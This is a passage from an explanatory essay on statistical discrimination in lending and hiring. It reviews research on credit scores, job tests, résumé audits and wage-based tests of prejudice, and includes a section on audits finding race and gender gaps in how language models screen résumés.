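Both findings are true of the same scores, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that no score can avoid both kinds of gap while the groups repay at different rates. Bakker and colleagues therefore turn to the difference in repayment itself. In the latest version of the study, DeLuca, English and colleagues (2026) report that by age 30, 73 percent of Black people and 36 percent of White people have been at least 90 days late on a debt. Observed income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 percent of such gaps between groups,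 according to Bakker and colleagues. Where people grew up matters a good deal, since children who spend longer in a place where others repay their debts are more likely to repay their own, even at the same adult income. The difference in average repayment thus results from earlier circumstances, a role Aigner and Cain gave to unequal schooling.

### Why the two studies disagree

Blattner and Nelson hold that better information about minority applicants would narrow the gap in approval rates, while Bakker and colleagues think a more accurate score would widen the gap in average scores. Both can be right because they consider different kinds of information. Blattner and Nelson's simulation makes each minority applicant's score more precise without changing the group's average risk. The estimate of a 130-point gap instead adds what race reveals about average risk, with no change in the precision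 of the file.

The effect of better credit scores also depends on what lenders already know. In the hiring example with unequal averages, a more reliable test helped group B if employers used group membership and hurt it if they did not. Blattner and Nelson's simulated lender is like the employers who used group membership, because it is assumed to know the average and the noise for each group. Real lenders are not allowed to use race. They can see that a file is thin, but a lender who obeys the law should treat thin files the same way whatever the borrower's race. The simulation may therefore be too optimistic about the effect of better scores under current law.

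Studies also disagree on the narrower question of whether scores understate minority borrowers' risk. Blattner and Nelson found that marginal borrowers in both groups defaulted at nearly the same rate, whereas Bakker and colleagues found large differences between groups at the same score. Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders use other information that corrects for what the score misses. The samples also differ, because mortgage applicants have better credit than the general population. The Black–White gap in median scores is 79 points among people with a mortgage but 139 points among everyone.

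How race is measured probably matters too. Estimating race from where people live puts some of them in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, notes that VantageScore has published its own finding of no statistical bias, using ZIP codes as a proxy for ethnicity.

Blattner and Nelson's main test might not have picked up the difference either. The AUC within a group depends only on the order of applicants' predicted risks, and adding the same amount to every minority applicant's risk would not change that order. Such a shift would affect average squared error. When they fitted separate formulas, that error fell slightly for minority applicants with a simple statistical model, from 0.142 to 0.140, and not at all with the most accurate model. So among mortgage applicants, race seems to have added little predictive information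 to a detailed credit file.

Researchers still disagree about where thin files come from. Blattner and Nelson describe a vicious circle in which people who cannot get credit do not build up a record, and so cannot get credit later. Lepage's employers face a similar problem, since they learn about a group only from the members they hire. Bakker and colleagues suspect that the circle often starts with a missed payment, after which lenders restrict credit and the file stays thin. The early delinquencies in their data are mostly on credit cards, student loans and bills such as phone or medical bills. The two accounts imply different remedies, because extra credit would help people whom lenders have wrongly shut out but might make things worse for people already struggling to pay.

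### Better formulas and new data

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about improving the formula. They trained a machine-learning model on the credit files of a million US households, using the same kind of information as ordinary scores, and tested it on defaults after the training period. Its AUC averaged about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used credit score. They estimate that the ordinary score puts 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category. Among people the industry classes as subprime, 17 percent of those the new model placed one category higher defaulted, compared with 48 percent of those it left in place.

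Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and most of these groups also moved up the ranking. Albanesi and Vamossy argue that this is because ordinary scores give too much weight to the length of a credit history, which penalises people who are new to credit but careful with it. Length of credit history accounts for 15 percent of the variation in the ordinary score and 8 percent in theirs.

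They present this as contrary to Blattner and Nelson, but the two studies' figures differ less than their conclusions. In Blattner and Nelson's tests, moving from VantageScore to machine learning raised the AUC by 0.066 for minority applicants and 0.058 for others. This shrank the accuracy gap between those groups by about a seventh, and the gap between low-income and higher-income applicants by about a tenth. On this evidence, a better formula improves accuracy for all groups, and slightly more for disadvantaged ones, but leaves most of the gap in place.

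More accurate predictions do not guarantee a group a better position. Albanesi and Vamossy describe a mortgage study by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who replaced a simple statistical model with a more flexible one. Predictions improved for every group, but Black and Hispanic borrowers lost ground relative to White and Asian borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy's results may differ partly because they compared their model with a commercial score whose weights they consider wrong. The gains they report are gains in rank, so every borrower who moves up displaces another. They did not observe lenders using the new ranking, and lenders might change their terms if they used it.

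Other researchers and lenders look to new data instead of new formulas. Bank-account records are an obvious candidate because they show wages and bill payments, which credit files leave out, and many people with thin files have an account. The payday-loan records are a reason for caution, because they also added information about people whom ordinary files describe badly, yet the gap in accuracy stayed the same. A new source narrows the gap only if it distinguishes reliable borrowers from unreliable ones *within* the group.

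A lender can also create information by lending. A small first loan works like the trial period that Cain proposed for workers, since a reliable borrower can use it to build a record. Blattner and Nelson think that new formulas alone may not be enough, and that people's opportunities to build a record may also have to change. Student loans give a rough indication of what happens when young people get credit regardless of their score. Among Black people who had any credit by age 20, the share whose first account was a student loan rose from 19 percent in 2004 to 56 percent in 2020. Bakker and colleagues found that over that period the Black–White gap in scores widened at age 25 and stayed about the same at age 40. Many of these borrowers did not keep up their payments, so the loan gave them a credit file with a default in it.

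## Evidence from hiring

Credit bureaus record who repaid, but nobody keeps a similar record of how well people do their jobs. Researchers who study hiring therefore rely on less direct evidence, such as test scores matched to later performance, one firm's personnel files, and employers' replies to invented applicants.

### Do tests predict less well for some groups?

Aigner and Cain based their premise that tests are less reliable for Black workers on a few studies of college grades and wages. Psychologists have since collected far more data. In *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests* (2011), Christopher Berry, Malissa Clark and Tara McClure pooled studies of cognitive ability tests from civilian jobs, college admissions and the armed forces. The correlation between test scores and later performance averaged 0.33 for White and Asian test takers,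 0.30 for Hispanic and 0.24 for Black test takers. The gap between Black and White test takers appeared in all three settings and was largest in the armed forces.

In the model, reliability is the squared correlation between score and productivity. Squaring the correlations of 0.33 for White test takers and 0.24 for Black test takers gives about 0.11 and 0.06. These are far below the 0.8 and 0.5 of the running example, partly because grades and supervisors' ratings are noisy measures of performance. If those measures track true performance equally well in both groups, the tests are about half as reliable for Black test takers as for White ones.

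However, these correlations come from people whom employers, colleges and the armed forces had already selected. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.5 for both groups, average ability is 100 in group A and 95 in group B, and an employer hires everyone who scores at least 110. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 in each full group. Among the people hired, it is 0.44 in group A and 0.40 in group B, because the scores of hired B workers are clustered more tightly above the cutoff. Philip Roth and colleagues used simulations in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings* (2014) to argue that selection could produce such gaps even if the tests were equally valid for everyone.

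Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, cite three large American reviews as evidence that test scores vary about as much among minority applicants as among majority applicants, and predict job performance about equally well for both groups. They build their model on that assumption and note that it departs from Aigner and Cain's.

In *College Performance Predictions and the SAT* (2004), Jesse Rothstein used University of California records and found that much of the SAT's power to predict grades comes from its correlation with the demographic characteristics of students' high schools. A score can therefore look more informative about an individual than it is, because it also reflects the individual's background. The same effect made the group-blind employer's pay line slightly steeper in the example with unequal averages. Rothstein's result concerns what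 the test measures, not which group it works better for.

The evidence favors Aigner and Cain's assumption that tests are more informative about White applicants over Phelps's opposite assumption. Berry, Clark and McClure found higher correlations between test scores and performance for White than for Black test takers in almost every setting with enough studies to compare. Roth and colleagues' objection could reduce the difference to zero, but it is no reason to expect higher correlations for Black test takers. The model depends on the difference among all applicants, and the size of that difference remains uncertain.

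### A job test in 1,363 shops

Between June 1999 and June 2000, an American retail chain replaced its paper application forms with computer kiosks. Managers had previously read the forms, interviewed promising applicants and decided whom to hire. At the kiosk, applicants also took a 100-item personality test, which measured conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion. The manager received a colour for each applicant: green for the top half of scores, yellow for the next quarter and red for the lowest quarter. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the hiring decisions, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring "red" applicants, who made up less than 1 percent of later hires.

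The shops switched at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare workers hired with and without the test in the same months, while allowing for lasting differences between shops. They had records of 33,924 hires, about a quarter of whom had taken the test. They measured productivity by how long a worker stayed, since the chain had introduced the test to reduce turnover. Half of all hires left within 99 days.

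Workers hired with the test stayed about 19 to 22 days (roughly 12 percent) longer on average. Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below White applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below, but the test had no measurable effect on the minority share of hires. Average stays rose by about 23 days for both Black and White workers and by 13 days for Hispanic workers, though the estimate for Hispanic workers was too imprecise to distinguish from the others.

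A test on which a group scores lower does not necessarily reduce that group's share of jobs. It would if managers had previously judged the groups equal. But the Black workers they hired without the test already left sooner than the White workers did, and in Autor and Scarborough's model this happens when managers' judgements reflect a difference in averages. The test then gives managers better information about each applicant without lowering their estimate of the group's average. Autor and Scarborough's simulations even show small changes in favour of minority applicants, as in the earlier hiring example where employers used group membership.

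Their argument depends on how biased the test is relative to the managers' judgement it supplements. If the test had been harsher on minority applicants than the managers were, it should have reduced minority hiring, and the few minority workers who passed, having met a higher standard, should have gained more in length of stay than other workers. The same should have happened if managers had been favouring minority applicants and the test had corrected this. Neither effect appears in the data.

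The managers and the test were therefore either both unbiased or equally biased. Autor and Scarborough prefer the first explanation because simulations without bias fit their data best. That conclusion is weaker than the comparison between shops because it relies on the model and on length of stay as a measure of productivity. Workers leave jobs for reasons other than ability, including how managers treat them. About 40 percent of the racial difference in length of stay disappeared when they compared workers within the same shop.

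The setting is closer to Aigner and Cain's model with a minimum score than to their model of pay. Most of these jobs paid the minimum wage, so managers couldn't offer less to applicants who seemed less promising, and they hired about one applicant in eleven. In such a market, a test can change who is hired without changing wages. It is unclear how far the result extends to other tests. A test with a much larger gap in scores between groups would cut minority hiring if managers' earlier judgements had not already reflected a gap of that size.

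Other evidence suggests that employers replace missing information with assumptions about groups. Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll (2006), cited by Autor and Scarborough, found that employers who check criminal records are more likely to hire minority workers. They concluded that, without the checks, employers discriminate statistically against Black applicants.

### What callbacks can show

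In a résumé audit, researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, and count how many employers respond. Because the qualifications are identical, a difference in callbacks must come from that sign. This suggests that employers discriminate against the group with fewer callbacks.

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed in 1993 that this doesn't follow, because the qualities a résumé leaves unknown may vary more in one group than in the other. Suppose a certain résumé implies the same average ability in groups A and B, but ability varies around that average with a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 7 in group B. Each employer calls back applicants whose chance of having an ability above 110 meets some threshold. If employers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, an applicant's callback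 rate equals that chance.

| Average ability the résumé implies | Callbacks, group A | Callbacks, group B | Callbacks, group B, if employers also take 2 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.9% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 110 | 50% | 50% | 38.8% |
| 120 | 84.1% | 92.3% | 87.3% |

No employer in the second and third columns is prejudiced or mistaken, but an audit using weak résumés would find that A applicants get twice as many callbacks, and one using strong résumés would find a preference for group B. The error can also hide bias. In the last column, employers treat every B applicant as 2 points worse than the résumé implies, yet strong B applicants still get more callbacks than strong A applicants.

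David Neumark proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). It requires an audit in which some résumés are better than others. In the table, improving the résumé from 100 to 120 moves group A from one standard deviation below the standard of 110 to one above it, a change of 2. The same improvement moves group B by 2.86, because B's standard deviation is smaller. Dividing 2 by 2.86 gives 0.7, the ratio of B's standard deviation to A's. Multiplying B's distances by 0.7 puts both groups on the same scale. In the third column, B's distances become −1 and +1, identical to A's, so there is no bias. In the last column they become −1.2 and +0.8, each 0.2 below A's, which corresponds to the deduction of 2 points.

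The method assumes that a better résumé adds as much to expected productivity in one group as in the other. This assumption fails in the Aigner–Cain model, where an extra point on the test raises predicted ability by 0.8 for an A worker and 0.5 for a B worker. A researcher using Neumark's method would take employers' weaker response to B's credentials as a sign that B's ability varies more. The method also doesn't show why employers deduct the 2 points. They might dislike the group or believe, rightly or wrongly, that its average is lower.

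Deb and Renou (2022), in *Which Wage Distributions Are Consistent with Statistical Discrimination?*, prove that callback rates alone can hardly ever distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination. Suppose employers call back everyone with a predicted ability above 110, and predictions average 100 in both groups. If 90 percent of A applicants have a prediction of 111 and the rest a prediction of 1, while 10 percent of B applicants have a prediction of 111 and the rest about 98.8, unprejudiced employers call back 90 percent of A applicants and 10 percent of B applicants. Such distributions of ability are implausible, and researchers who rule out implausible distributions can learn more from callbacks than the theorem allows. But ordinary callback gaps are only a few percentage points, and plausible differences in variance can produce them.

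### Where callback gaps are largest

In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements across the United States in 2016 and 2017. All the applicants were new college graduates, with names that suggested White, Black or Hispanic men and women. Employers called back about 15 percent of applicants. Across all jobs, the callback rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men than for White men, and 1.4 points lower for Black women.

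In management jobs, callbacks for Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28 percent lower than for White men. A Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a White man got from five. The gap for Black men was 1.7 percentage points in office and administrative jobs, compared with 5.1 in management. Hispanic women had no significant gap in the main comparison.

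Braun and colleagues explain this with a relative of the Aigner–Cain model. In their model, employers see verifiable facts, such as a certificate, and also form an impression of how well an applicant would fit. The facts are equally accurate for everyone, but impressions of minority applicants are noisier, possibly because employers read their applications less closely, as in the attention experiments. Jobs that involve analysis and dealing with people depend more on impressions, so the gaps should be larger there than in routine jobs.

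Aigner and Cain's 1977 model assumes that employers know how reliable each signal is and rely less on noisy ones. In Braun and colleagues' model, the weight employers give to impressions depends on the job, regardless of how accurate the impressions are. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted pattern would weaken or reverse if employers weighted signals by their accuracy. Their evidence therefore doesn't test the behaviour that Aigner and Cain assume.

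The researchers assigned credentials to résumés at random, so they could test whether verifiable facts close the gaps. They split the jobs into halves by how much hiring depends on judgement, and compared White men with everyone else.

| Credential | Narrowing of the gap, jobs with structured criteria | Narrowing of the gap, jobs that depend on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Internship in sales and client contact | 4.1 points | About none |
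| Programming and data-analysis skills | 3.7 points | About none |

The gap in jobs with structured criteria was only about 2 points, so these estimates imply that applicants with the credentials got more callbacks than White men. That difference is well within the margin of error. Studying abroad also raised callbacks but didn't narrow the gap, perhaps because employers took it as a sign of family wealth.

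Random assignment makes the effect of a credential within each kind of job convincing, but it doesn't explain why the effect differs between kinds of job, which also differ in pay, applicants and much else. The difference is also less certain, because it is significant at the 5 percent level when each advertisement counts as a separate observation but not when the analysis allows for similarities within occupations. The broader pattern, in which gaps rise with a job's reliance on judgement, depends on a few large occupations, and Braun and colleagues put the effective number at about 11. They also note that a larger audit, of 108 big American employers, found no clear relation between racial gaps and job tasks when comparing jobs within the same firm.

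Braun and colleagues do not try to separate prejudice from prediction, and either could produce their results. A manager who dislikes Black applicants has more freedom to act on that dislike when the decision rests on "fit" than when an applicant holds the certificate requested in the advertisement. Clear criteria may help in both cases because they leave less room for prejudice and noise, but a credential will not help if nobody uses it in the decision.

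### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly use software to screen applications, and researchers have begun to audit language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real job postings and pairs of invented applicants who were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. For 24,024 pairs, each model answered yes or no to interviewing each applicant by phone.

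| Model | Callback rate for White names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 points (not significant) |

Among models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, four showed no significant gap, and none significantly favoured White names. Results by gender shifted too, with the 2023 model favouring men and ten of the twelve later models with results favouring women. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train models to behave well caused the change, but the study didn't test this, and its panel includes only one model from before 2024.

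In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions to 2,484 anonymous résumés, then asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. Every model's average salary estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions, whether the model was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent. Part of the gender gap came from wording, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". In a smaller test with the same wording in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in some models but not in others.

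A gap between identical résumés shows that the name changed the answer. This is statistical discrimination only if the name helps to predict a quality the employer cares about. An audit cannot check this, because the applicants are invented and never do the job. The reversal in Gao and colleagues' results is evidence against reading all the gaps as accurate predictions. The 2023 model favoured White names and other models favoured Black names, but White applicants cannot be both better and worse on average than Black applicants with the same résumé. At least some of the models must have relied on a mistaken association or on a preference that came from their training.

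If men earn more than women with the same record because of earlier discrimination, a model that predicts salaries accurately will give men higher figures. An employer who bases offers on those figures will repeat the discrimination.

Language models are easier to study than employers. Researchers can give the same model thousands of weak and strong résumés, as Neumark's correction requires. They can also add a reliable test score and see whether the gap between groups shrinks, as it should if the model uses the name only to make up for missing information. Applicants have less reason to care whether the cause is missing information or prejudice, since US law forbids employers to use race or sex in either case. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against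 Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Telling distaste from prediction

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2025), Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel proposed a test of discrimination for data that include outcomes. It combines two older methods, one comparing how often decision-makers accept members of each group and the other comparing how well the accepted people turn out. Either method can mislead on its own, but Gaebler and Goel proved that, under a certain condition, at least one of them must be right. Under that condition, if both indicate discrimination against the same group, that group has faced a higher standard.

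Suppose groups A and B both have an average ability of 100, and the ability test has a reliability of 0.5 for both. A prejudiced employer requires a predicted ability of 110 from A workers and 115 from B workers. It hires 7.9 percent of group A, whose ability averages 113.2, and 1.7 percent of group B, whose ability averages 117.5. Comparing hiring rates and comparing the ability of those hired both correctly indicate that B workers face a higher standard. If instead group B's average is 95 and the employer requires 110 from everyone, it still hires 1.7 percent of group B, but their ability averages 112.5. The two methods then disagree, because B workers are hired at a lower rate but are also less able on average than the A workers hired, so the combined result is inconclusive.

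The condition is that, as predicted ability rises, the ratio of A applicants to B applicants must always rise or always fall. Gaebler and Goel report that this is roughly true in data on lending, education and criminal justice. It is true when groups differ only in their averages, but not when the employer's test is more reliable for group A, because A workers then outnumber B workers among both the highest and the lowest predictions. In the running example with a cutoff of 90, the employer hires a smaller share of group A, yet the A workers it hires are better on average. Both methods would indicate discrimination against group A, although the employer held everyone to the same standard. Combining the methods can therefore give the wrong answer in the case that Aigner and Cain considered most important.

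Most data on pay don't include output. In *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages*, Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou (2024) give a test that needs only wages. They assume that both groups are equally productive on average and that pay rises with predicted productivity by the same rule for everyone, though pay need not equal output. Suppose A workers earned more than B workers at every rank, so that the tenth-best-paid A worker in a hundred earned more than the tenth-best-paid B worker, and so on. Because the pay rule is the same, predicted productivity would also have to be higher for A workers at every rank, and so higher on average. But accurate predictions average to the group's true mean, which is the same for both groups, so statistical discrimination alone cannot produce this pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues also prove that statistical discrimination can produce any other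 pair of wage distributions.

| Rank in own group | A pay | B pay | B pay, if employers deduct 3 out of distaste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd percentile | 81.6 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| 10th percentile | 88.5 | 90.9 | 87.9 |
| 50th percentile | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 90th percentile | 111.5 | 109.1 | 106.1 |

The table uses the running example. In the third column, B workers earn more than A workers at the bottom of the pay range and less at the top, which statistical discrimination explains. In the last column, employers are prejudiced, but the worst-paid 5 percent of B workers still earn more than the worst-paid 5 percent of A workers, so the test would miss the prejudice. If its assumptions hold, the test gives few false alarms, but it misses moderate prejudice.

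In the United States, Black workers earn less than white workers across the whole wage range. Deb and Renou cite 2019 figures showing that Black workers' hourly wages were 91 percent of white workers' at the 10th percentile, 76 percent at the median and 69 percent at the 90th. Bharadwaj and colleagues used census data from 2017 to 2021 on men aged 30 to 55 who worked full time in 11 broad occupations. They estimated what Black men would earn if employers paid them as they pay white men with the same education, age and region. Black men earned less than this estimate at every rank in management and professional jobs, which the researchers discuss in most detail. They report similar results for the other occupations and attribute the difference to distaste.

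This conclusion depends on the assumption about average productivity. In the example with averages of 100 and 95 and equal reliability, A workers earn 5 more at every rank, although no employer is prejudiced. Bharadwaj and colleagues answer that Black men have usually overcome more obstacles to reach a given level of education, so they are probably at least as able as white men at that level. To be safer, they compared Black men who had a two-year college degree with white men who had only finished high school. The white men's pay rule still gave higher wages at every rank. The result reversed when the Black men had a full college degree. They also used an older survey to compare men with the same past wages, occupations and test scores, and again found that Black men earned less, though not significantly less among the lowest paid.

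Differences in school quality between the groups could explain the gap without distaste only if they mattered more than two years of college. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate how large the difference in productivity would have to be, assuming that an extra dollar of output raises pay by at most a dollar. For men in professional jobs with a high-school education, it is at least $11,563 a year. The corresponding figure for the difference between Black men with a two-year degree and Black men without one is $8,664.

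Under the test, a false belief that Black workers are less productive counts as distaste. The test also assumes that employers care only about expected productivity, which rules out Aigner and Cain's risk discount. Bharadwaj and colleagues show that if pay can also depend on uncertainty, any pair of wage distributions is consistent with statistical discrimination between equally productive groups, so wage data alone cannot confirm or refute the risk-discount model.
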